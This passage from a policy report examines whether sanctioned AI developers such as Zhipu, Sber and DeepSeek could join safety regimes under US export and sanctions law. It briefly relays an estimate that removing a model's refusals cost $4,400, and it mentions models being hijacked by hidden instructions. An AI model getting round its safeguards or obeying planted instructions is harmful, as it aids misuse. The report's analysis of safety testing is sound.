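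Officials would then need a way to tell a good framework from a bad one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a possible method, scoring twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such scores measure what a company has promised, so BIS would still need the external review to find out what the company had done.

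### Offering the same bargain to Zhipu

#### What Washington would have to give

A similar offer to Zhipu would require much larger concessions. The US government would have to license chips to a company whose Entity List entry carries a presumption of denial and that is also subject to the chip controls because of where it is based. Taking delivery in another country would not avoid these restrictions, according to Wise's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*.

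Relaxing the second restriction has some precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The policy calls for independent testing of the chips' performance, but not of any model. Officials could in principle add a condition about model safety, as they could for G42. Zhipu's own listing would remain an obstacle.

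The harder problem is that Washington mainly feared G42's ties to China, which G42 could address by dropping Huawei, selling its Chinese investments and bringing in American shareholders. Zhipu can't do the same because it is itself a Chinese company. The US government listed it for helping to modernise China's military, and more computing power would help with what the listing was meant to prevent.

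Access to more chips would also help Zhipu build more dangerous models sooner. The deal would reduce overall risk only if the safety conditions lowered risk by more than the extra chips raised it. A published safety framework probably would not be enough, but it might be enough if Zhipu gave foreign testers early access and agreed not to release model weights until they had reported.

#### What Beijing would allow

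The Chinese government would probably reject the security terms that G42 accepted. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and back-door risks in its H20 chips, and officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. American inspections or location checks inside Zhipu's data centres would raise the same objection. Beijing might also want a say over foreign access to unreleased models, especially if it adopts its draft restrictions on exporting the weights of the largest models.

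It would have much less reason to object to a safety framework, which contains no model weights and doesn't require letting foreigners into a data centre. But Zhipu already promised in Seoul to publish one, so the United States would be giving chips in exchange for something it was already owed. Other developers might conclude that breaking a pledge could get them a better offer.

#### How much Chinese chips weaken the offer

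Zhipu can also do without American chips to some extent, so it can refuse conditions it dislikes. In January 2026 it announced an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. After 19 months on the Entity List, it released GLM-5.3, which CAISI put only about four months behind the leading US systems in cybersecurity.

The offer still has value. If Chinese developers had all the computing power they wanted, they would have little reason to rent it abroad, and BIS would not have needed a rule in November 2026 to restrict the practice. American chips probably become a little less valuable to them with each new generation of Huawei's.

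A smaller offer might suit both governments better. An American or allied data centre could lend Zhipu enough computing power to run safety tests, with outside evaluators present, and keep the right to cut off access. A few hundred chips would fall below the November rule's threshold, and they would allow a lot of testing while adding little to Zhipu's ability to train a model. The host would still need legal advice, because of Zhipu's listing and because BIS has questioned whether some earlier rentals were lawful. Zhipu might also decide that so little computing power was not worth the scrutiny.

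Moonshot would be an easier developer to start with. It is not known to be on the Entity List, so officials would have to relax only the chip controls, and they already review some chip licence applications case by case. The British and American institutes have also tested one of its models before the weights were released. A chip licence could require Moonshot to give the institutes fuller access next time and to wait for their results before releasing the weights.

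## Sber and full financial sanctions

The US government can attach safety conditions to its dealings with G42, and could in principle offer terms to Zhipu, because American companies are allowed to do at least some business with both. They are barred from almost all business with Sber, which has been on the SDN List since April 2022 and is therefore subject to an asset freeze. Sber still actively develops AI, and anyone can download many of its models.

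### The GigaChat models

Sber presented its newest language models, GigaChat 4 and the smaller GigaChat 4 37B, in late November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). A few days earlier, Vedomosti had called the upcoming model the largest in Russia and reported expert estimates that it cost 4–6 billion roubles to develop.

ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, describes a model that can plan a task, use other software and correct its own errors over several hours and more than a hundred steps. Sber released it under the permissive MIT licence. In Sber's own comparison with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral, GigaChat 4 ranked in the leading group overall and first in Russian conversation.

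Sber's models have improved quickly. In June 2025 its engineers published *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on an earlier generation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that if GigaChat was typical of Russian models, Russia would not compete at the frontier and would struggle even among small open models (Import AI, 2025). By July 2026, the *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* page on Hugging Face showed that summer's model almost level with DeepSeek V3.2 on average across 15 tests. It solved 42.6 per cent of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 8.6 per cent for Sber's previous flagship.

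### Sber's status in the United States, Britain and the EU

On 6 April 2022, the US Treasury froze the assets of Sberbank, which is still the parent bank's formal name, and 42 subsidiaries. The Treasury gave the bank's importance to the Russian economy as the reason (U.S. Treasury, 2022). Sberbank held about a third of the country's bank assets, and the Russian government owned most of the bank. The subsidiaries include Sberbank Technologies, an IT company. The freeze also applies to any company at least half owned by Sberbank, so Sber could not avoid it by moving GigaChat into a new subsidiary.

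Britain froze the bank's assets in the same week, as RMA's *New U.S. Sanctions Target Sberbank and Alfabank* (2022) noted. The EU cut Sber off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system that June and froze its assets in July. Britain and the EU also restrict IT consultancy for clients in Russia, so a European evaluator who privately advised Sber on repairing a model might break those rules even if the advice were free.

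Nothing suggests that any of the three lifted its sanctions on the bank in 2025 or 2026. The Treasury did remove Sergei Maltsev, a former deputy chairman, from its list in June 2026 (RIA Novosti, 2026). He was the third former Sber manager to be removed, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, and had left the bank in 2022. Removing former managers from the list doesn't make it easier to work with Sber itself.

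### Why even a membership fee is a problem

Export law would let an American safety forum accept dues from Zhipu, because it restricts what people send to a listed company, not what they receive from it.

The Treasury restricts dealings with the sanctioned party, regardless of what is exchanged. OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022) define property to include copyrights, patents and "services of any nature whatsoever, contracts of any nature whatsoever". If Sber paid the same dues, the forum would have to put the money in a blocked account and report it. The membership agreement would be a prohibited contract. Waiving the dues wouldn't help, because organising meetings for Sber or sending it reports would still be a service.

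A forum can also break these rules by accident. Civil liability is strict, so the Treasury can fine an organisation that didn't know it was dealing with a blocked party. Published technology is generally outside the export rules, but publication is often no defence under sanctions.

### The Russian maintainers of Linux

Open-source programmers had to deal with these rules before AI evaluators did. In October 2024 the leaders of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, removed eleven Russian developers from their roles as maintainers, who mostly review other people's changes to one part of the code. Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, cited sanctions on Russia as the reason and said that the requirements were "not just a US thing".

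The project's leaders explained little else at the time. Three months later, the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel, published more detailed advice in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). The advice distinguishes between receiving work from an SDN-listed company and working with that company.

Suppose an engineer at such a company finds a memory bug in Linux and sends in an unsolicited fix. The project may read, rewrite and use the fix. Its developers should not discuss it with the engineer, ask for changes or help diagnose the bug, since any of these could count as a service to the engineer's employer. They should also be wary of code that mainly benefits the listed company, such as a driver that makes its processor work with Linux. A project that requires contributors to sign a licence agreement can't accept the engineer's work, because the agreement is a contract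 over intellectual property.

By this reasoning, someone employed by a listed company can send code to Linux but can hardly maintain part of it, because a maintainer has to discuss changes with other developers every week. The kernel's leaders were therefore probably right that such a person could not remain a maintainer, though they could have explained the decision much better.

The distinction is the foundation's own interpretation, and the foundation acknowledges that the Treasury has never clearly said how sanctions apply to open source or standards work. Other projects have used the advice anyway. In April 2025, developers of OpenBMC, which makes server management software, cited it in a discussion about some of their maintainers (Fertser, 2025).

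### The exemptions and their limits

The advice that developers may receive code relies on an exemption for information and informational materials. Most US sanctions programmes include this exemption, but the Treasury left it out of the Russia regulations. Those regulations exempt only the official business of the US government and the United Nations, and personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

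The exemption for informational materials should still apply, because Congress wrote it into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for these sanctions. The Act gives the president no power to regulate the import or export of such materials. An evaluator who downloads GigaChat can rely on the Act, but would have a simpler defence if the regulations repeated the exemption.

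Where the Treasury has written out the exemption, it has also limited it. Another programme's rules, reproduced by FindLaw, exclude made-to-order material. The definition in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, from the rules on drug trafficking, also excludes exports of controlled software that is not publicly available, which could affect an evaluator who sent Sber private testing software.

The Treasury also issues general licences, which are standing permissions that require no application. In the version of the Russia regulations checked in February 2026, OFAC allowed certain legal services, emergency medical care, and the official business of the US government and a short list of international organisations. None of these licences covers publishing, research or warnings about security flaws. Anyone who wants to do something else must apply for a specific licence.

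### Four kinds of contact with Sber

#### Accepting its signature on a pledge

Sber could announce that it will follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments without anyone breaking the law. The British and South Korean governments could probably add its name to a web page without giving it money or anything else of economic value. American officials involved in the decision could rely on the licence for official business.

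An American non-profit that ran its own pledge would have to be more careful. It could report that Sber had made a promise, but signing an agreement with Sber would mean contracting with a blocked party. It also could not help Sber keep the promise without a Treasury licence. METR, which advised G42 on its safety framework, would need one to do the same for Sber.

#### Testing its open models

Testing is the easiest of the four. An American evaluator can download GigaChat 4, run it and publish the results, by the same reasoning that lets Linux developers use an unsolicited fix. That reasoning comes from the Linux Foundation, which was writing about source code, and the Treasury is not known to have ruled on model weights. The model's MIT licence helps because users don't have to sign or pay anything.

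Americans have handled Sber's models openly for some time. Hugging Face, a New York company, has hosted GigaChat 3 weights since November 2025 (ai-sage, *GigaChat3* collection, 2025). The Treasury is not known to have objected, which is some reassurance but not a ruling that hosting is lawful.

Alongside GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Sber released the base model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when an ability such as software repair appeared, which they can't do with Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

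Setting up the test could be harder. The Hugging Face instructions for running GigaChat 3.5 in SGLang and vLLM, two common open-source programs, include fetching code that the two projects had not yet merged. New code often waits for ordinary reasons, and nobody has connected this delay with sanctions. But code that makes a blocked company's model work in someone else's software resembles the foundation's example of the processor driver. If the evaluator gets a strangely low score, as Japan's institute first did with GLM-5.3, it can't safely ask Sber's engineers what went wrong.

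#### Giving it private safety advice

An American would probably need a specific licence to send Sber a confidential report on GigaChat's safeguards, even free of charge. The exemption for personal communications doesn't cover a useful report, because the report is something of value.

Publishing a general method for strengthening the safeguards of open models would carry much less risk than providing a private fix for GigaChat. Sber could read the method like anyone else. The evaluator should choose the topic and finish the work without consulting Sber, so that nobody could say it was made to order.

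The licence for official business covers employees, grantees and contractors of the US government, so CAISI could warn Sber of a dangerous flaw, or pay an outside evaluator to do it, without a specific licence from the Treasury. The Commerce Department's controls on exports to Russia might still apply to the technical details. CAISI is not known to have contacted Sber.

#### Sitting with it in an ISO or UN meeting

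Treasury rules don't prohibit an American from attending a meeting with someone from Sber, listening to a presentation or reading a draft that Sber has already written. The legal difficulty arises when they improve a draft together, which is the purpose of standards committees. The Commerce Department's exemption for standards work doesn't apply to Treasury sanctions.

The general licence for international organisations covers the UN and its specialised agencies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but only for official business that their employees, grantees or contractors carry out. An ITU official may therefore send documents to a Sber delegate. An engineer whom an American company sends to an ITU meeting normally doesn't work for the ITU in any of these roles, so might still need a licence to give Sber technical help. A separate licence covers US government delegates.

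ISO is not on the list. It is a private association in Geneva, and Switzerland froze Sberbank's assets in August 2022. Sber's engineers would attend as delegates of Russia's national standards body, which gives ISO some distance from the bank. But an American who coached one of them on a safety proposal would still arguably be providing a service to Sber. The cautious course is to address comments to the whole committee and avoid working on a text with Sber alone. This is workable in a committee of thirty people but would be nearly impossible in a drafting group of four.

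### Sber's pledges in Russia and abroad

Sber was among the first companies to sign Russia's code of AI ethics in October 2021, before the Treasury froze its assets. The code is voluntary and consists mostly of general principles.

Its managers have also joined a newer pledge on AI agents that write software. ITWeb reports that Kirill Menshov, a senior vice-president of Sberbank, and Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister of digital development, were among the first to sign a manifesto at the AI Journey conference. Under the manifesto, a person sets the agent's goal, grants its permissions, accepts the result and can stop it. Companies that join must follow four principles, including clear limits on an agent's authority and checks on its work. These rules are sensible for a model that can act alone for hours, but they govern how companies use agents. As reported, the manifesto does not require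 developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing its weights, or set a limit on those abilities above which they must withhold the weights.

Sber has sought foreign partners mainly in China and the other BRICS countries. It belongs to Russia's AI Alliance, which in December 2024 launched an international network with associations from several BRICS countries. In early 2025 a senior executive said that Sber planned joint research with Chinese scientists. Neither project is known to have produced a safety commitment comparable to the Seoul text.

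Organisers of Western-led safety regimes have apparently never invited Sber to take part, so nobody knows whether it would accept. The Seoul commitments have no Russian signatory, and Russia did not attend the Bletchley or Seoul summits. NeurIPS will not consider papers by Sber's researchers.

### How much Sber's absence matters

Until recently, a criminal looking for an open model to help with hacking had much better options than Sber's GigaChat. In July 2026, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 13.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 29.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was also far below the one CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 that month, though the two tests used different settings. Demand for GigaChat also seems to have been low. Hugging Face's page for the main version of 3.5 Ultra showed 1,308 downloads in a month.

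Sber reported that GigaChat 4 scored 85 points for programming and gained 15 points in agent work over the previous version. Its published comparison leaves out the leading closed American models and includes no results for hacking or biology. Sber's announcement of an earlier model also left out the leading closed American models and compared that model with open-source rivals instead, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Training on coding can also improve a model's hacking, as it did with GLM-5.3, but no government tester is known to have checked GigaChat 4 for this.

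Even if GigaChat 4 is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, it adds less danger because GLM-5.3 was already openly available. Sber's absence from global safety regimes could do more harm inside Russia, where the bank has very many customers and can deploy agents to handle their money. A foreign tester who found a fault in those agents would have no easy way to tell the bank. Sber's absence would become a greater concern if its models overtook the Chinese open models, or if China restricted exports of its largest weights and GigaChat became the strongest model anyone could download.

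CAISI or UK AISI could test how capable GigaChat 4 is at hacking without Sber's participation by running it through ExploitBench. This would probably cost less than $1,000 if GigaChat 4 costs about as much to run as GLM-5.3.

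## The arguments for and against inclusion

The general argument for including a listed developer has three premises: its models can cause harm in other countries, taking part in a safety regime would make it more careful or reveal dangers, and nothing easier would work as well. There is good evidence of harm, but little evidence about what participation achieves, because no listed developer is known to have given foreign testers more access than the public gets.

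### Harm in other countries

Anyone can download Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated the most capable open model for hacking when it came out. The model's refusals offer little protection against a determined criminal. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report, relays an estimate that cutting the refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent cost $4,400.

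Criminals have already used Chinese models abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

A faulty model can also harm people even if nobody misuses it. Airbnb's customer assistant, which runs on modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny also reports that researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

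One argument against inclusion is that a safety regime could leave out every firm on the Entity List and still cover much of the danger, because it could invite DeepSeek and Alibaba's parent company, neither of which is listed. The argument is strong for excluding Sber, since GigaChat adds little risk while stronger models are free to download. If the regime is meant to limit the spread of hacking ability, the argument is weaker for excluding Zhipu, which recently contributed more to that spread than any other developer.

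### What participation would change

Critics' best evidence against inclusion is Zhipu's record. The company signed the Seoul pledges but apparently never published the framework it had promised. It released GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay, which it did not connect with the pledges.

Supporters can reply that a pledge is the weakest kind of participation, since nobody checks whether a company keeps it. Early access for testers has a better record. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Zhipu also sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to fix flaws that would let someone hijack a customer's account. But OpenAI also had to keep its own government's trust, which gave it a reason to cooperate with CAISI that Zhipu lacks. The argument justifies trying early access with a Chinese developer, though the trial might fail.

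The developers may not want to take part. In July 2026, Chinese technology firms declined to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress, and observers saw the refusal as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The delegation arrived while the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company might well avoid congressional advisers at such a time and still talk to a testing institute in Singapore or Tokyo, but anyone planning an invitation should still expect that the company or Beijing may decline it.

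### Whether something cheaper would do

Outside testing is very cheap, as the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 showed, and the testers don't have to negotiate with anyone. The developer's participation adds little to measuring what a finished open model can do.

Participation would help most in the weeks before a developer releases a model's weights, while it can still fix a fault in every copy. Early access is therefore more useful with an open-weight developer than with a company like OpenAI, which can update its public models at any time. An open-weight developer should also give up less by granting early access, since a company that plans to publish its weights in two weeks loses little by sharing them with a tester today.

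Another objection is that chip controls are the easier safety measure, because a developer with fewer chips builds weaker models. Zhipu's progress since its listing suggests the controls don't work well for this purpose, but nobody knows how capable its models would be if it had been able to buy all the chips it wanted. In any case, the US government can block all chip sales to Zhipu and still let an American evaluator warn the company about a flaw.

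China could also test its own developers strictly. This would probably change their conduct more than any foreign invitation, since Beijing can forbid a release. Without some way to check the results, foreigners would have to take a rival government's word for them.

### Security costs

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of joint safety work. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

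Safety knowledge is often dual-use. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also improves their performance. American advice on training GLM to refuse dangerous requests might therefore help Zhipu train it to do other things. A list of prompts that got past the refusals would be much less useful to Zhipu for other purposes.

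Testers also reveal what they are looking for. If CAISI gave Zhipu the questions from a private test, Zhipu could train on them, and the next score would partly measure preparation. Sharing questions about biological or chemical weapons would be worse, because a well-chosen set shows which steps experts consider hardest. Testers can reduce these risks by reporting results by broad category and keeping the questions private.

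The third drawback depends on why a developer was listed. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation, and anything that improves GLM might also improve it for the military, though how much depends on the finding. A Chinese officer who runs GLM on a closed military network has no use for better refusals and can train them away. But the officer would benefit if Zhipu learned how to stop hidden instructions from hijacking the model, or how to make it respect its user's limits, because both make it more dependable. An evaluator concerned about military use should therefore be more careful with findings about reliability than with findings about misuse. This is slightly awkward, because the reliability repairs are also the ones that would most help businesses that use GLM.

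### The House report on Zhipu and the Chinese military

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page study of Chinese open-weight models in American products. The committees' investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Staff examined documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academics.

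Most of the study concerns American companies' dependence on Chinese models, but an annex deals with Zhipu. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports the annex's main claim, that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

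The committees separately cite military purchasing records:

| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use on a military office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Development work for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax's models | Writing software and building agents on a network without internet access |
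| 2 July | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July | DeepSeek | A cyber training range, including "intelligent attack" |

#### How strong the evidence is

The purchasing records are weak evidence about Zhipu's own conduct, because they show what military buyers wanted, and a buyer can download an open model without telling its developer. IANS notes that the committees cite no real operation that relied on DeepSeek. GLM appears in only one of the notices in the press account, and that notice predates Zhipu's listing by three months. The others list models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, none of which is known to be on the Entity List as a parent company. Disqualifying developers from safety work because of military interest in their models would exclude almost every leading Chinese developer.

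The visits matter more, because they suggest a relationship with the company itself. August was when Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights and gave its most sensitive hacking features only to vetted partners. Officers from a cyber espionage bureau might have come to discuss those features, or for something as ordinary as buying office software. The published claim doesn't show which, and the committees' moderate confidence means they could be wrong about the channel altogether. The committees also prepared a classified annex, which may contain better evidence, but an evaluator has to rely on what is public.

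There is also an older connection. According to *Bloomberg* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German article on the news agency's findings, four Zhipu founders worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This is weaker evidence than a current visit, because researchers may know little about who funds a joint project.

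Together, this evidence is reason enough for an evaluator to assume, as a precaution, that a private report on how GLM-5.3 attacks hardened software would reach the 1st Bureau, though it might not. It gives much less reason to withhold a warning that the model's safeguards fail, because the bureau could find that out by downloading the weights.

#### Recommendations and replies

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, partly by giving their developers access to federal computing. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. They also want Chinese models evaluated systematically, which testers can do with downloaded weights. None of the recommendations described in the press would stop an evaluator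 from reporting a flaw to Zhipu or make reporting easier.

The proposed standard for identifying the model inside a product would help safety work considerably. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised it. If CAISI had published a warning about Moonshot's model before then, Cursor's users would not have known that it applied to them.

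Zhipu does not seem to have answered the claim about the visits. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three American companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Airbnb and DoorDash had told the investigators that they had not paid a Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the study and said that companies looking for lower costs would ignore security and safety.

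China had already rejected one of the study's main pieces of evidence, the September advisory that accused six Chinese developers of distillation. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the commerce ministry describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the accusation to suppress Chinese companies, but its reply doesn't address the military visits.

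The White House may prefer something milder than the chairmen proposed. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. This would discourage companies from using the models while avoiding new restrictions that might anger Beijing.

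### DeepSeek's delayed listing

The same wish to avoid a quarrel with Beijing has kept DeepSeek off the Entity List. Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved in 2025 the listing of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. At least 75 were Chinese entities working on advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models, according to Sputnik's *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), which relays the Reuters story.

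#### Why officials approved it and then waited

The committee regarded the companies as national security risks but has not published its reasons for each one. According to Stan, a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. In a bipartisan report that April, the House Select Committee on China (2025) had already accused DeepSeek of passing American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party and of training its models on material unlawfully obtained from American models.

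The delay was for diplomatic reasons. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) cites a source who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies because doing so might worsen trade tensions. Philip Luck of CSIS said the government had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS didn't answer Reuters' question directly, but said it routinely used the Entity List among other tools.

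Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded by urging Washington to stop politicising trade and technology. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, said the delay would be a positive signal if the story was true.

#### Whether the delay still holds

DeepSeek was still unlisted in early December 2026. The wider pause has at least one exception, since the Commerce Department listed Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary on 24 November.

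The delay could end quickly. Trump and Xi extended the trade truce by only two months at their September summit, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The Commerce Department would not need another committee vote if the 2025 approval is still valid, but the department has not said whether it is.

#### What a listing would change for safety work

An American evaluator can currently send DeepSeek most ordinary unpublished findings without a licence. If BIS listed DeepSeek for all items subject to the EAR, as it has Zhipu, the evaluator could probably no longer send it confidential technical findings. Evaluators could still download its models, publish their results and work with its staff on published standards.

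Two precautions would limit the damage from a listing. An evaluator that wants a private channel with DeepSeek could set it up now and decide in advance which findings to publish, since it could keep sharing published findings after a listing. BIS could also write the entry more narrowly, so that it restricts chips, equipment and software but not reports of flaws in DeepSeek's own models.

The delay also weakens the case for using the Entity List to decide who may join a safety regime. US officials have accused both DeepSeek and Zhipu of helping China's military, but only Zhipu is listed. A pledge or forum that excluded listed firms would accept DeepSeek today but might have to expel it if trade talks failed, even if its safety practices had not changed. Organisers would do better to ask what a developer's models can do and whether it has kept its earlier promises, and then check what the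 law lets them send it.

### Who gains credit

A company gains some credibility by joining a safety regime. Zhipu appeared in Seoul beside OpenAI and Google, and a government choosing between models might reasonably have taken that as a sign of comparable care. If Zhipu has published no framework, it has kept that credibility without doing the work. The same is true of any Western signatory that missed the deadline, so this is mainly a reason to check members' compliance. The hosts could note beside each company's name whether and when it published a framework. This would take almost no effort and would not require them to expel anyone.

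Including a firm with possible military connections is also risky. A later disclosure about Zhipu and the 1st Bureau could embarrass the organisers and make Western politicians less willing to support the whole regime. Organisers can reduce this risk by making clear that membership is a company's promise to manage the dangers of its models, not a judgement on its customers.

Exclusion also weakens a safety regime's legitimacy. The Frontier Model Forum and the international network of testing institutes appear to have no Chinese members, and Beijing has already founded its own organisation. Countries that use Chinese models because they are cheap may see little reason to follow safety rules that American companies and their government wrote without the models' developers. The NeurIPS dispute suggests that even a short, mistaken exclusion can strengthen people in China who want separate institutions.

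A regime can leave out one company without cutting off its country, so the harm from exclusion is easy to exaggerate. China took part in the Bletchley summit while Huawei was on the Entity List, and the Chinese government can represent its companies at the UN. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write together more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American work on AI safety. The charge that a regime is a Western club is much more convincing when it has no Chinese members.

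### Proposals for partial inclusion

Most of the drawbacks of inclusion come from particular kinds of information, so it makes little sense to treat inclusion as all or nothing. Five arrangements would let a listed developer take part in some safety work but not the rest, and each suits different materials.

| Arrangement | Published methods | Private findings about dangerous capabilities | Model weights |
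|---|---|---|---|
| Areas favoured by Bucknall and colleagues | Shared protocols fit well | Agree on how to report a danger, without exchanging the details | Develop common security standards while keeping weights private |
| Export exemption for safety work | Unnecessary | Its main use | Exclude, except perhaps to return a developer's own copy |
| Exchange through governments | Unnecessary | Short warnings about serious dangers | Unlikely to be acceptable |
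| Neutral tester | Can apply the same test to everyone | Useful if the tester makes the findings itself | Can hold a developer's unreleased weights |
| Publication by default | Already lawful | Suits summaries, and some details after a delay | Too risky to be a default |

#### Choosing safer subjects

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical work against the four risks they identify. They find that research on verification and shared protocols is easier for rivals to cooperate on than joint infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against attempting the other two.

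Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. They mostly record what all parties already know, so writing them together should neither advance the technology nor reveal secrets. The paper recommends a common definition of an AI incident, which would be particularly useful now that the United States and China have agreed on an incident channel without publicly settling what should trigger an alert. The main danger is political, because a government or company may push for rules that favour its own products, as critics say Chinese firms have done in telecoms.

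Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. If Zhipu's Chinese partners reported that GLM-5.3 had passed a test, foreign inspectors could try to confirm the result without repeating the whole evaluation. The idea is modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector could similarly confirm that a result is accurate without learning anything else about the AI model. This would suit a listed developer because the sensitive information would stay in its own country. But many of the methods are immature. A partner that helps design one could also build in a way to cheat, so one proposal is to develop the methods openly and pay people who find flaws.

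A Cold War example in the paper shows that rivals can share something more sensitive when it can be separated from the technology it protects. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent an unauthorised person from detonating a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety findings can be shared in the same way. For example, one developer can warn another that its model gives out usable instructions for a toxin without repeating the instructions. A method for training a model to recognise every such request is much harder to separate from general skill at training models.

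The paper has two limits as a guide to dealing with listed firms. It compares the risks of cooperation but doesn't measure the benefits, and cooperation on evaluations may be worth more than cooperation on protocols even though it is riskier. The paper also covers rivals in general, so a private discussion with Zhipu may still need a licence even if the paper classes the subject as safe.

#### An export exemption for safety work

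BIS excluded standards work from the EAR on the condition that the standard is published. Regulators could not simply apply that rule to safety work, because evaluators don't want to publish the findings that need an exemption. The permission to tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities is a better model because it depends on what the information is for and whose equipment it concerns.

A safety exemption along these lines could let a US evaluator tell any developer on the Entity List about a dangerous fault in that developer's own model. BIS could keep the standards rule's limit to low-level technology, so that nobody could use the exemption to send instructions for making a pathogen. It could also require the evaluator to keep a copy of each report, and exclude from the exemption training data and software that would improve the model beyond repairing the fault.

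Telling a developer what is wrong with its model is hard to separate from helping to improve it. If an evaluator shows Zhipu why GLM-5.3 follows hidden instructions, Zhipu can build a more secure model for everyone, including the Chinese army. BIS accepted a similar problem with Huawei because it judged that repairing the company's equipment would benefit many people besides the Chinese state. Officials could reasonably start with faults that let the public misuse a model, because fixing those benefits the military least, and see whether developers act on the reports before extending the exemption.

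BIS is not known to have considered such a rule. The rule would also not help Sber, because the Treasury would have to issue its own general licence.

#### Governments and neutral testers

Exchange through governments suits urgent warnings, but it would be slow for routine findings, and officials may prefer to keep a flaw secret if they can exploit it. A neutral organisation might handle more, but Americans could not use it to get around export controls. They would still need a licence to send a controlled report to an institute in Singapore if they knew the institute would forward it to Zhipu.

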